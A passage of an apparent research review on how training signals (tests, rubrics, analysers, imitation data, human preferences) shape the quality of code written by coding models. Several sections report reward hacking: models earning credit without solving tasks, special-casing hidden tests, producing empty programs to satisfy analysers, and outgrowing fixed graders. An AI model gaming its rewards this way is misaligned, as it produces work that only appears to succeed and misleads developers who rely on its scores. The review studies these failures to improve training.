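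Patches that passed the tests but got a low rubric score are more relevant to code quality. For these patches, 54% of the failed criteria were useful, for example in showing that a patch hid a bug without fixing its cause. The other 46% were redundant, allowed only one particular fix, or were otherwise mistaken. GPT-5, a language model, made these judgements, so they are weaker evidence than a programmer's review would be.

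Human-written patches that the projects had accepted also lost marks, averaging 0.82 on rubrics by Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a reward, such a rubric would sometimes penalise a good solution for differing from the one the rubric was written for. Random inconsistency seems to be a smaller problem, as only 2% of Sonnet's criteria got different verdicts when the judge repeated its grading five times. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training with these rubrics to future work, partly because a model might learn to exploit them.

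### What developers disclose about their rewards

Several companies have already put quality signals into training, but most of what is known about them comes from product announcements. Cognition describes three kinds of grading for SWE-1.5. Tests check correctness, rubrics grade code quality and the general approach, and an agent tries out finished features in a web browser. Teo and colleagues write that many training tasks combine all three, but they don't measure the rubrics' effect. They call the training relatively small in scale and expect much stronger effects on code quality in later models.

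Five months earlier, OpenAI (2025) made a related claim in an addendum to its system card (a safety report) for o3 and o4-mini. It said it had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, using reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before they accept it. *Introducing Codex* repeats the sentence almost word for word. The sentence leaves open whether the preferences entered training through human ratings, a reward model, rubrics or simply the choice of tasks.

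Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) gives more detail about the reward for its coding model Lumen Outpost. Cosine reduces the reward, even for a successful edit, if the edit adds needless branching, duplicates something the project already has, leaves dead code behind or departs from the conventions of the surrounding code. Small patches and reuse of existing functions earn more. These adjustments target the incentive to copy a shared function instead of changing it. A grader can detect the copy only if it has access to the rest of the project, and Cosine says it evaluates each edit together with the surrounding code.

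Cosine reports that Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher on the Slop-Bench test than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. Cosine calls this a gain of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. The comparison covers all of Cosine's training, so the penalties may account for only part of the gain. In these announcements, neither Cognition nor Cosine compares its model with a copy trained on tests alone.

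Counting Cursor, which used style rewards for Composer 2, four companies claim to have trained for more than passing tests. Others may do the same without announcing it, so it is unsafe to assume that a released coding model learned from test results alone unless its developer has published the full reward. SWE-1.5, for example, was trained with a quality reward. If it adds a needless exception handler, the reason can't be that the reward was missing, but it might be that the reward was weak or badly designed.

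### Code that satisfies the score but not the reader

The easiest way to avoid warnings is to write less code. REAL's early runs with only an analyser reward produced empty programs. Kadam cites another study in which nearly empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a formula based on length and complexity. The reinforcement-learning methods in his review that avoided this problem all combined the quality reward with a reward for correctness.

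Requiring correctness rules out empty programs. But a program that special-cases the hidden tests could still be short, use clear names and produce no warnings, and so earn full marks for both correctness and quality.

Less blatant failures are probably more common. Kadam cites a user study of a tool that revises code until CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, reports no more problems. Reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. In another study he cites, a model repeatedly revised its own code, and requiring each revision to pass a static analyser raised the rate of hidden security problems from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser's rules did not detect when a revision had removed a protective check. Neither study used the analyser as a training reward, but a model trained on such a reward would have the same incentive to satisfy only the rules.

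Security offers a clearer test because researchers can attack a program and see whether it holds up. Kadam compared 29 security techniques with the original model, choosing the best of about four attempts. Twenty-three of the techniques produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only six produced more programs that both worked and withstood the security tests. Readability has no equivalent of an attack, so a similar gap would be much harder to detect.

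Language-model judges tend to err in the opposite direction from analysers, by favouring length. In a study of preference training that Kadam cites, rewarding length alone produced most of the improvement that the full reward model did. In another study, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. A reward from such a judge could make code more verbose, which is one of the faults Cognition's rubrics are meant to fix. Kadam found no study of code that controls for length.

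Researchers seldom check for these side effects. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten of the techniques reported to improve the targeted quality had no reported result for correctness. A method that removed warnings by making code harder to follow would look like a success in most of these studies.

### Graders that a model outgrows

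These failures also tend to get worse as training succeeds. The Qwen Team argue in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed grader stays reliable while the model it trains keeps improving. At first, higher scores go with better work, but a good enough model finds ways to score highly without doing better work. Improving the grader helps until the model finds ways around the new version too. The Qwen Team tried four kinds of reward on their own models, including tests and rubrics, and conclude that developers have to keep rebuilding their graders as the model improves.

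The best evidence for this comes from tests. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran 20 controlled GRPO experiments on software repositories and repaired flaws in the tests as training exposed them. The overall rate of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without solving the task, fell from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of unseen tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Repairing the tests before training worked less well, because some flaws became visible only when the model could exploit them. Cognition has experts try to fool its graders, a process it calls reward hardening, which would miss the same kind of flaw if done only before training.

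Quality graders are likely to be harder to repair than tests. If a wrong program passes, a developer can write the missing test and confirm that the program now fails. Correcting a rubric that overrates a badly organised program requires someone to read the code and recognise the problem, and competent readers don't always agree. The two people who rated most of the code in Kadam's experiments used the same written scale, yet he reports that their agreement was only moderate.

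## Imitation training and the style of contest code

Imitation training pulls a model toward the style of the code in its training data, whether good or bad. Developers might hope that it has already taught the model good habits, since quality graders are hard to maintain, and the critics who say reinforcement learning erodes good habits assume something similar. But some of the data comes from programming contests, where people have good reasons to write short, cryptic programs. Many developers also take their test-reward tasks from these contests, so it can be hard to tell whether a model's habits come from the reward or from the contests.

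### What next-token prediction rewards

In imitation training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers this loss:

```
loss = average of −ln p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)
```

The loss depends on names and layout as well as logic, but it doesn't measure whether they are good. Suppose that 30% of the exception handlers in the training data catch every error and 70% name a specific one. A model that gives the catch-all version a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives the catch-all only 10%, its loss is 0.76. Imitation training therefore penalises a model for making clean code more likely than it is in the training data.

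The probabilities also depend on the preceding text, so the model learns where each style tends to occur. *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) measured this for code smells, which are signs of poor design in code that may still work. Using methods from GitHub projects, the study calculated the probability that two models, CodeLlama and Mistral, assigned to the smelly parts, given the code leading up to them. The average probability was above one half for 10 of 13 smells, and about 0.8 in both models for overly broad exception handlers. This shows that the models readily continue with such a handler once the surrounding code leads up to one, though, as Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how often they write one unprompted.

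### Faults in the training data reappear in the output

Estimates of how much bad code a corpus contains vary widely between studies. Velasco's group used only projects with at least 3,500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and Pylint still reported a smell in 34% of the methods. Da Silva Santos (2022) presented figures for three training sets, where 39% to 97% of samples had a smell unrelated to security. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found faults in only 5% of 4.4 million Python functions. They attribute much of the difference to Pylint, whose most common warnings in the earlier work were about indentation and long lines. They had automatically reformatted the functions in their dataset and used a different tool, Semgrep.

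Their main experiment tested whether a model trained on code with such faults reproduces them. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on all 4.4 million functions and another copy on the 4.2 million left after they removed faulty ones. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep found faults in 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The copies hardly differed in correctness, and solved 51% and 50% of HumanEval problems respectively.

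This is good evidence that models copy faults, but it is little evidence about readability. Of the 686 rules that Improta and colleagues used, 582 concerned security and 16 concerned maintainability. They also removed comments from the training functions, and they measured the output with the same tool they had used to clean the data.

The first copy often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did the same thing. Both faults were rare in the human-written functions. A small model can therefore write poor code because it imitates imperfectly, even with no test reward and few bad examples to copy.

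In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote faulty code instead of removing it. They had a language model rewrite Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub, to remove code smells reported by the analyser SonarQube. They then fine-tuned three models on the original or the rewritten functions. The table shows how many smells SonarQube found in 1,000 functions written by each model.

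| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on originals | Fine-tuned on rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Imitating ordinary GitHub code made all three models slightly worse by this count. Most of the smells were badly formed names, whose number barely changed. The other smells, such as deep nesting and leftover code, rose from 99 to 173 across the three models. After fine-tuning on the rewritten code, they fell to 52.

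The naming rule is shallow. In one example, it rejects a function called `Eq` and requires lower-case names of at least three characters, so it would accept `foo`. Still, in a small survey, ten experienced developers accepted 83% of the smell-free snippets without changes and marked 77% of the smelly ones for rewriting, which suggests that the smells matter to programmers.

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. It found that smells in model-written code correlated strongly with those in human-written code, and suggests that training data is the cause. But certain tasks might also lead people and models to make similar mistakes. The fine-tuning experiments largely avoid this problem by giving the same tasks to differently trained copies of a model.

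### What filtering changed

Public code varies in quality, and model developers have filtered it in increasingly elaborate ways. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a progression from simple rules, such as removing duplicates, to scores from language models. An intermediate method removes text that an existing model predicts poorly, which favours common code over unusual code but not necessarily good code over bad. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes scoring code files, then using the best several times, the middling ones once and the worst not at all.

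Some filters do target readability. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team had a language model score 222,066 code files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores and applied it to all their GitHub files. They removed only about the lowest-scoring 10%, because they also wanted variety. A filter like this excludes the worst code, but the model still learns to imitate nearly everything else.

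The most informative comparison of filtering methods comes from Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the same Python corpus:

- Removing files that scored below 7 out of 10 on Pylint cut the corpus by a third and raised HumanEval scores by a little over one point.
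- Filtering by a language model's ratings, which covered readability and modularity, added less than one point to that.
- Having a language model rewrite the files to follow Google's Python style guide raised scores by more than seven points.
- A second rewrite, which made each file self-contained and its algorithms more efficient, added at least five more.

All these gains are in passing tests. Fujii and colleagues used benchmark results, not the readability of the trained model's code, to decide whether to keep each step. They would probably have considered a filter that made the model's code clearer but no more correct a waste of computation. Test results can therefore influence a model's style through the developer's choice of data, well before reinforcement learning begins.

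Rewriting also replaces human habits with those of the rewriting model. The style rules that Fujii's group applied include descriptive names, modular functions and error handling. A language model that applies the error-handling rule too often could fill the corpus with unnecessary exception handlers, and a model trained on that corpus would learn to write them too. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it is another possible source of the over-defensive code that critics attribute to test rewards.

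The critics' third premise, that earlier training favoured good code, is only partly true. Imitation trained models to write like ordinary public code, which developers had cleaned up to varying degrees, mostly to make it correct.

### What contest code looks like

In competitive programming, contestants race to write programs that solve short, precisely stated problems. One common exercise gives a list of numbers followed by a series of questions, each asking for the sum of the numbers between two positions. A contestant might answer it in C++ like this:

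```cpp
#include <bits/stdc++.h>
using namespace std;
#define ll long long
#define f(i,a,b) for(int i=a;i<=b;i++)
ll s[200005];
int main(){
    int n,q; cin>>n>>q;
    f(i,1,n){ int x; cin>>x; s[i]=s[i-1]+x; }
    while(q--){
        int l,r; cin>>l>>r;
        cout<<s[r]-s[l-1]<<"\n";
    }
}
```

The program stores running totals in `s`, then finds each sum by subtracting one total from another. A reviewer at a software company would object to nearly every line. The names are single letters, and everything happens in one function. The two `#define` lines are macros, abbreviations that the compiler expands, and `f` hides an ordinary loop. The array is global, so any other function could change it. The program doesn't check its input, so a list of 300,000 numbers would run past the end of the array.

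These habits make sense in a contest. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), contestants typically have about three hours to solve five to ten problems, and a server runs their programs on hidden tests. Single-letter names are quick to type and often match the letters in the problem statement. Macros also save typing, and contestants can reuse them in later contests. C++ fills a global array with zeros, so the first total needs no special treatment. The problem statement guarantees the size of the input, so checking it would waste time, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards.

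These habits are distinctive enough to matter in research on identifying who wrote a program. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) describes the personal templates, macros and input wrappers that recur in experienced contestants' code, and treats contest data as an unusually favourable setting for this task. Teachers see the same habits, and *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) proposes bonus credit for solutions that students have tidied and explained, to separate "code that wins a contest" from "code that communicates".

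A contest is close to a pass-or-fail test reward applied to people, and people respond by writing code that others find hard to read. This is weak support for the critics, because contestants race a clock and type by hand, and a model does neither. Contest code is also terse and has almost no error handling, quite unlike the verbose code full of try-catch blocks that Cognition complained about.

Contest code does compare well on some measures. Da Silva Santos reports that 69% of the samples in APPS, a set of contest problems with solutions, had a smell unrelated to security, compared with 39% for Code Clippy, a collection of GitHub code, and 97% for CodeXGlue, another widely used training set. APPS had the fewest security smells of the three, at 1.6%, perhaps because a program that reads numbers and prints an answer offers little to attack.

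### How contest problems reach a model

Contest problems appeal to developers because they come with clear instructions, tests and many correct solutions. CodeContests, for example, has 13,328 training problems, with over a hundred solutions each. Contest code can enter a model's training at several stages.

Models can learn from contest code during pretraining. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) took an existing collection of contest problems and solutions, had DeepSeek V3.2 produce versions with and without written reasoning, and added them to the model's code corpus. Developers later fine-tune models on solution sets such as APPS, CodeContests and TACO, or on reasoning traces in which a stronger model works through a contest problem and then writes the program. The final programs in these traces are in the stronger model's style, which may be tidier than a contestant's.

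Many test-reward tasks come from the same sources. The 12,000 tasks ganler used for Code-R1 came from TACO and LeetCode, a site for practising interview and contest problems. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME was trained on APPS, CodeContests, TACO and problems from Codeforces, a contest site. Li and colleagues tested their trained models on problems from LeetCode and AtCoder, another contest site.

During reinforcement learning, the model is given only the problem and writes its own programs, so it has no contestant's code to copy. It may still write in contest style, because a contest problem resembles the text that preceded contest solutions in pretraining. The reward then reinforces whichever of those programs pass, and some of the style could spread to ordinary tasks.

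ByteDance pretrained Seed-Coder on the filtered files, then fine-tuned the reasoning version on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to CodeContests and other contest problems. It then trained that version with GRPO on largely the same problems, with no KL penalty. If the finished model wrote shorter names than the base model, the cause could be the imitated solutions, the contest problems or the test reward.

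Comparing it with Seed-Coder's instruct version, which ByteDance trained from the same base to follow instructions, would not settle the matter, because test results shaped both versions. The instruct version learned from about 20,000 preference pairs, and ByteDance used unit tests to decide which answer in each pair was better.

ByteDance also observed that the instruct version often fell back into patterns from its fine-tuning data during reinforcement learning, so it started the reasoning version from the base model instead. The remark is brief and concerns patterns in general, but it suggests that habits learned by imitation can become more prominent under a test reward that doesn't measure them.

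### How to separate the two causes

A researcher could separate the effect of imitating contest code from the effect of test rewards by training four copies of one base model. Two copies would learn by imitation, one from contest solutions and one from ordinary code. The other two would learn from a test reward, one on contest tasks and one on ordinary tasks. All four copies and the base model would then write programs for the same new prompts, and the researcher would compare the programs that passed their tests.

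The invented figures below show the share of passing programs that use mostly one-letter names, depending on which cause is at work.

| Training | If contest data is the cause | If the test reward is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20% | 20% |
| Imitation of ordinary code | 20% | 20% |
| Imitation of contest solutions | 40% | 20% |
| Test reward on ordinary tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Test reward on contest tasks | 40% | 40% |

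Running only the base model and the last row would not distinguish the explanations, because both predict a rise from 20% to 40%. The full design could also reveal a combined effect, in which the test reward changes names only when the tasks come from contests. Adding a copy trained on contest problems reworded as ordinary requests would help, because contest statements themselves often use variables called `n` and `k`.

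Exception handlers would be better evidence than names. Imitating contest code should make handlers rarer, since contestants almost never write them. Test rewards on contest tasks give a model little reason to add them, because the tests use only valid input. If the copy trained with test rewards on ordinary tasks wrote many more catch-all handlers than the others, contest data could not explain the difference.

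REAL comes closest to this design because it used both imitation and test rewards, on algorithm problems derived from APPS and on other tasks. Its clearest decline in code quality, the collapse in security, occurred on database tasks, so contest data probably doesn't explain it. However, REAL measured different properties on the two kinds of task, which limits the comparison.

In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to clean up contest solutions from APPS and CodeContests. The model first renamed variables, changing `d` to `graph` in one example, and then split the programs into small functions. The researchers used the problems' tests to confirm that each program still worked, then fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on either the original or the cleaned solutions.

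On the introductory APPS problems, the model solved 18.7% in a single attempt after training on the original programs and 22.7% after training on the cleaned ones. Renaming alone raised the original score to only 19.2%, so most of the gain came from the restructuring. Training on solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch gave 21.1%, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-3.5's own skill, but the higher score with the cleaned programs suggests that cleaning the human solutions also helped.

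This result is evidence that programs don't have to be in contest style to pass contest tests. It also supports the idea that clean structure makes correct code easier to write, at least for a model that learns by imitation. Improta's group, however, found no gain in correctness from cleaner data, but they only removed faulty functions, whereas Jain and colleagues improved the structure of the programs they kept.

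Jain's group scored the trained models on correctness and used a single program to illustrate the readability of their output. Xue and colleagues used SonarQube's limited rules to measure naming and nesting in the output of models trained to imitate ordinary code. None of these experiments measured readability after training with a test reward, on either contest or ordinary tasks.

Jain's paired solutions would allow a smaller experiment. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on the original contest solutions and another on the cleaned ones, then train both with the same test reward on the same problems. If the KL formula describes real training well, each copy's passing programs for each problem should stay about as clean or messy as they were before the reward training. If test rewards themselves make code worse, the code from the copy fine-tuned on cleaned solutions should gradually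 get messier.

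## Whether human ratings ever rewarded readable code

Models learned to write like ordinary public code by imitating it, so a strong preference for readable code would probably have to come from preference training. The critics assume that people comparing pairs of answers chose the ones with clearer code, which taught reward models to favour clarity until test rewards displaced that signal. That could only have happened if raters noticed readability and let it decide some of their choices. Researchers have measured how well people judge code and what reward models learn from preference data, but rarely for readability alone.

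### How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

The formula that reward models use to predict choices from scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Rearranged, it gives the gap between two answers' scores as the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses one over the other:

```
score_A − score_B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)
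```

The invented figures below are for pairs of programs that differ in only one respect.

| How A differs from B | Raters who choose A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| A works and B fails | 90% | 2.20 |
| A is longer | 60% | 0.41 |
| A is easier to read | 55% | 0.20 |
| In no way that raters care about | 50% | 0 |

If these effects add up, a long, tangled program gains 0.41 for its length and loses 0.20 for being hard to read. It scores 0.21 more than a short, clear program that does the same thing, and raters would choose it about 55% of the time. Although these raters like readable code, the reward model would still score the tangled program higher.

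A small gap for readability could also mean that raters care about it but seldom notice it. Suppose raters who notice the difference choose the clearer program 80% of the time. If everyone noticed, the gap would be 1.39. If only one in five noticed and the rest chose at random, the clearer program would win 56% of comparisons and the gap would shrink to 0.24.

Training can amplify even a gap of that size. In the KL formula, a score gap g multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by exp(g/β). If 40% of the reference model's programs are clear, a gap of 0.24 raises that share to 46% at β = 1 and to 88% at β = 0.1. So a weak preference for readability could have changed models' style a lot, unless a stronger preference opposed it. But training amplifies a preference for length in the same way. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the ratio of a longer answer's probability to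 a shorter one's by about 58.

### Early raters were not chosen as programmers

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the best-known early model trained on human preferences, describes a team of about 40 contractors who rated answers. OpenAI screened them on how well they handled sensitive text and how closely their rankings agreed with its researchers', not on programming skill. It asked them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Instructions about code were very rare in the training data, so these ratings can't have taught the model much about readable code.

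Later raters saw more code but found it hard to judge. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to catch bugs in code so that human raters can give more precise feedback. Raters who need help finding bugs may have little attention left for names and structure.

The early results don't suggest that raters strongly preferred clean code either. Kadam cites a study in which static analysers found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. But we can't tell whether the ratings improved or worsened its style without the same count for the model before preference training.

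### What experienced developers could judge

Liu's group measured how well programmers judge code when they take their time. They recruited 18 developers. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. Three developers compared each pair of Python programs and voted on which was better on a given criterion. The researchers already knew the answer from running tests, counting processor instructions or applying a security analyser.

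| Property | Pairs | Average minutes per developer | Developers' majority vote correct | Llama 3.1 405B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 6.8 | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Speed | 352 | about 9 | 74.9% | 78.3% |
| Security | 207 | about 9 | 59.7% | 99.0% |

The developers were much better than the best language model at recognising working code, partly because they could test it by hand. They did worst on security, where they rated 73.9% of the pairs equally secure and each tie earned half a mark. When they did pick one program as safer, they were right about 87% of the time. None of them reported low confidence in any category.

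The security result shows that a real difference between two programs can barely affect the votes. Programmers can see readability without specialist knowledge, unlike security, but if raters call three-quarters of the pairs a tie, a reward model still has little to learn from, however good their judgement is on the rest.

Liu and colleagues did not score readability separately, and no test could have determined which code was more readable. They collected general preferences, which are closer to what a model developer would use for training. DeepSeek V2 wrote eight solutions to each of 309 tasks, and for each task the researchers chose the two whose text differed most. Developers picked the one they would use, or skipped the pair if neither seemed better. Only 145 pairs, or 47% of the tasks, had no conflicting votes. The best language model predicted the developers' choice in 71.7% of these.

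Some disagreement is reasonable, since one program may be clearer and the other more thorough. But a reward model trained on one vote per pair would treat one rater's preference as a fact about the code. Liu and colleagues did not ask the developers to weight correctness, style and length separately, so the 145 choices don't show which of these decided them.

Careful judgement is also expensive. Each comparison took developers a total of 23.4 minutes, which Liu and colleagues costed at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would cost $610,000, and experienced programmers earn far more than the minimum wage. A company that needs many comparisons therefore has good reason to use faster raters, less skilled raters or a model instead.

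### What changes when raters can run the code

It is hard to tell which of two long programs works just by reading them, so *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public website that runs the code. A visitor types a request, and two anonymous models answer it. The site shows both programs with their results, such as a working web page or game. The visitor can try out the results and edit the code before voting for one program, declaring a tie or rejecting both.

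Over five months the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run. Visitors were unpaid but could use the models for free. Fifteen volunteers with programming experience also took part and followed written guidelines. Twelve had at least three years of Python experience, but far fewer had much experience with JavaScript, the main language of web pages.

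Voters could also say which answer was better for correctness, efficiency, explanation, maintainability or interface design. These ratings were optional, and the main ranking of models uses only the overall vote.

Zhuo and colleagues tested how much the results of running a program matter by asking 15 language models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with logs and screenshots as well. Thirteen models improved. The share of votes predicted correctly rose from 54.6% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 58.7% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Random guessing among the three possible outcomes would match about a third of the votes. Two InternVL3 models got worse, apparently because they handled the extra material badly.

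The experiment suggests that the votes depended on behaviour that is hard to see in the code. It doesn't measure how people's choices change when they can run code, because it changed only the model judges' input. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery look equally plausible as text, but one produces a much better page when run, and a person can vote for that page without reading either program.

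When raters run the code, their ratings therefore probably become better evidence of whether a program works and weaker evidence of whether it is readable. A vote cast after trying a program has much in common with a test result, although the critics contrast the two. The vote also reflects the rater's taste in colours and layout, which tests don't measure, but not necessarily any taste in code.

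A programmer who chooses between suggestions in a code editor has more reason to read them, because the chosen code goes into a real project. Copilot Arena collects these choices, so it would be a better place to check whether people favor readable code. However, Zhuo and colleagues list only 114 openly released examples from it, compared with 4,731 from their own site.

### A readability score that counts comments

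Some preference data does include readability as an explicit criterion. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,000 coding instructions, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 14. The instructions are split evenly among five criteria: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability and coding style. GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than a person, rated all 40,000 answers from 1 to 5 and gave reasons.

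The judge's readability instructions are mostly about comments. The judge has to assess how comments and documentation help a reader, and whether they are concise and relevant. Code with "little to no helpful comments/documentation" gets the lowest mark. In one published example, the judge calls a program clear but gives it 2 out of 5 because its comments are minimal. The top mark in the same group goes to an answer whose comments explain every main stage of the algorithm and compare it with an alternative.

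Under these rules, the three-line function for the second-largest number could score badly because it has no comments, though it hardly needs any. The version with the useless flag could score well if it had a comment above each branch. A model trained on such ratings would learn to comment heavily, which helps some readers but doesn't fix tangled logic.

Weyssow and colleagues then fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on the data and applied direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The trained model beat much larger models on all five criteria when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, though the gains were smaller when GPT-4-Turbo was. The model also solved more HumanEval problems than before, so learning these preferences did not make its code less correct.

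Comments can also mislead a judge about whether code is correct. Liu and colleagues trained models to compare programs without comments, then tested them on programs with comments. Accuracy at picking the correct program fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for a model based on Mistral Nemo and from 59.5% to 53.3% for one based on Mistral 7B. Judgements of speed and security hardly changed. The researchers suspect that confident comments made faulty code look right. Nobody seems to have run the same test on paid human raters.

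### Longer answers tend to win

Length has a similar effect, with stronger evidence from outside programming. Singhal and colleagues, whose work Kadam summarises, studied preference training for general answers and found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in reward. They traced this to the reward models, which had learned to score longer answers more highly. A reward model may learn this without any direct preference for length, because good answers to many questions are more complete and length is an easy sign of completeness.

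For code, this could favour extra comments, checks for unlikely errors and examples of use, all habits that critics complain about, because they make an answer longer and make it look thorough. A rater who has two minutes and can't find a bug in either program might reasonably trust the one that seems to handle more cases. If so, preference training would have encouraged verbose, over-defensive code before any test reward did. GRPO's length bias, by contrast, favours shorter answers among those that pass.

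The link to code is still a guess, because Kadam found no study that tested it. A chat answer can also get longer because the explanation around a program grows while the program stays the same. To tell longer code from longer explanations, a researcher would have to count tokens inside and outside the code before and after preference training, and compare programs that do the same job.

### What reward models learned about readability

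The most direct evidence comes from testing reward models on pairs of programs that differ in readability. Paul and colleagues' benchmark for Themis has about 1,500 such pairs, nearly all from changes to GitHub projects. A reward model is right if it scores the later version higher, which random scoring would do half the time.

| Reward model | Correctness pairs | Readability and maintainability pairs |
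|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89% | 66% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87% | 75% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 75% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 88% |

Nemotron, Skywork and Athene, which are general-purpose reward models, scored the tidied version higher 66% to 75% of the time, so their scores reflected readability somewhat, though much less than correctness. AceCodeRM, which was trained on test results, did only a little better than chance, and its 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse. This fits the critics' view that human preferences contain information about readability that tests lack. But CodeScaler-8B, which was also trained on test results, reached 73%, so the pattern has at least one clear exception.

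Themis shows that a reward model can learn readability much better from suitable data. Its human data comes mainly from programmers' accepted work, not from paid raters. For the benchmark, Paul and colleagues collected single-file changes from projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues, keeping only changes that had been merged through a pull request and not later reversed. Language models then removed changes with mixed or unclear purposes and wrote an instruction for each before-and-after pair. The training data combines earlier changes from other projects, collected the same way, with programming-contest solutions and model-written code.

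The people behind this data had skill, time and a stake in the result, since they would have to work with the code afterward. But nobody asked them which of two versions was easier to read. The data consists of changes that projects accepted and that language models classified as intended to improve readability. The label therefore rests partly on a model's judgment, and some of the changes may only have made code comply with a project's formatting rules.

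Paul and colleagues also trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on one criterion at a time. The version trained only on correctness pairs in this stage was right on 62% of the readability pairs, so learning to recognise working code also gave it a slight preference for readable code. The version trained only on readability pairs was right on 71% of them, while the versions for the other four criteria scored between 83% and 90% on their own criteria. Readability seems harder to learn from this kind of data, although the amount of data may have differed between criteria.

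Whether the instructions ask for readability also matters. The full 8-billion-parameter model was right on 86% of the readability pairs when its instructions named that criterion, and on 83% when they listed all five. Human raters asked only to pick the better answer may similarly give readability less weight, though these figures don't measure how much less.

### How much of the signal there was to displace

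General preference training probably did reward readable code, but weakly, and it seems to have rewarded code that looks careful at least as much. The best evidence that it rewarded readability comes from the scores of the general-purpose reward models. The evidence against a strong effect is that experienced developers had difficulty agreeing and that length and comments influenced ratings. A study that Kadam cites, which included industry workshops, found that practitioners prioritise readability and maintainability, but a programmer who sincerely values readability can still choose the longer answer in a quick comparison.

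The idea that test rewards displaced this signal also requires that preference training covered people's taste in code. It probably didn't for DeepSeek-R1, whose preference pairs left out reasoning tasks such as coding, or for Seed-Coder's instruct version, whose training used unit tests to pick the better answer in each pair.

Developers can also combine preference rewards with test rewards. Masud and colleagues recommend keeping preference rewards for secondary goals and, where possible, applying them only to programs that pass their tests. Raters would then compare only passing programs, so style would be more likely to determine which one they prefer. Length and appearance would still influence raters, who would need instructions that distinguish these from readability.

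Developers of the leading commercial models have published little that would show whether human ratings rewarded readable code. They seldom say what share of the comparisons involved code, how well the raters could program, how much time they had, or whether they could run the programs. Developers also usually don't release the reward models used to train their products.

A company that has kept an old reward model could test whether it rewarded readability without hiring new raters. It could remove the comments from pairs of programs that behave identically, such as the two versions of the second-largest-number function, match their length, and score them. If the clearer program still scored much higher, the critics would have evidence that the model rewarded readability and that later training could have lost this. If the advantage disappeared after these changes, the model had mostly favoured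 the appearance of good code.

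## Code quality across model generations

If training on human ratings led models to write clean code and training on test rewards then undid that, older models should have written cleaner code than newer ones. Nobody seems to have measured the same property on the same tasks across the whole period, so the evidence comes from studies of models released before 2024 and separate comparisons of models released since late 2025.

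### Poor code before test rewards spread

Models often wrote poor code before reinforcement learning on tests became a major stage of training. In an early study that Kadam cites, about 40% of 1,689 programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. On the EffiBench benchmark, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written solutions. Nearly half of the ChatGPT programs discussed earlier, which also date from this period, had style or maintainability problems.

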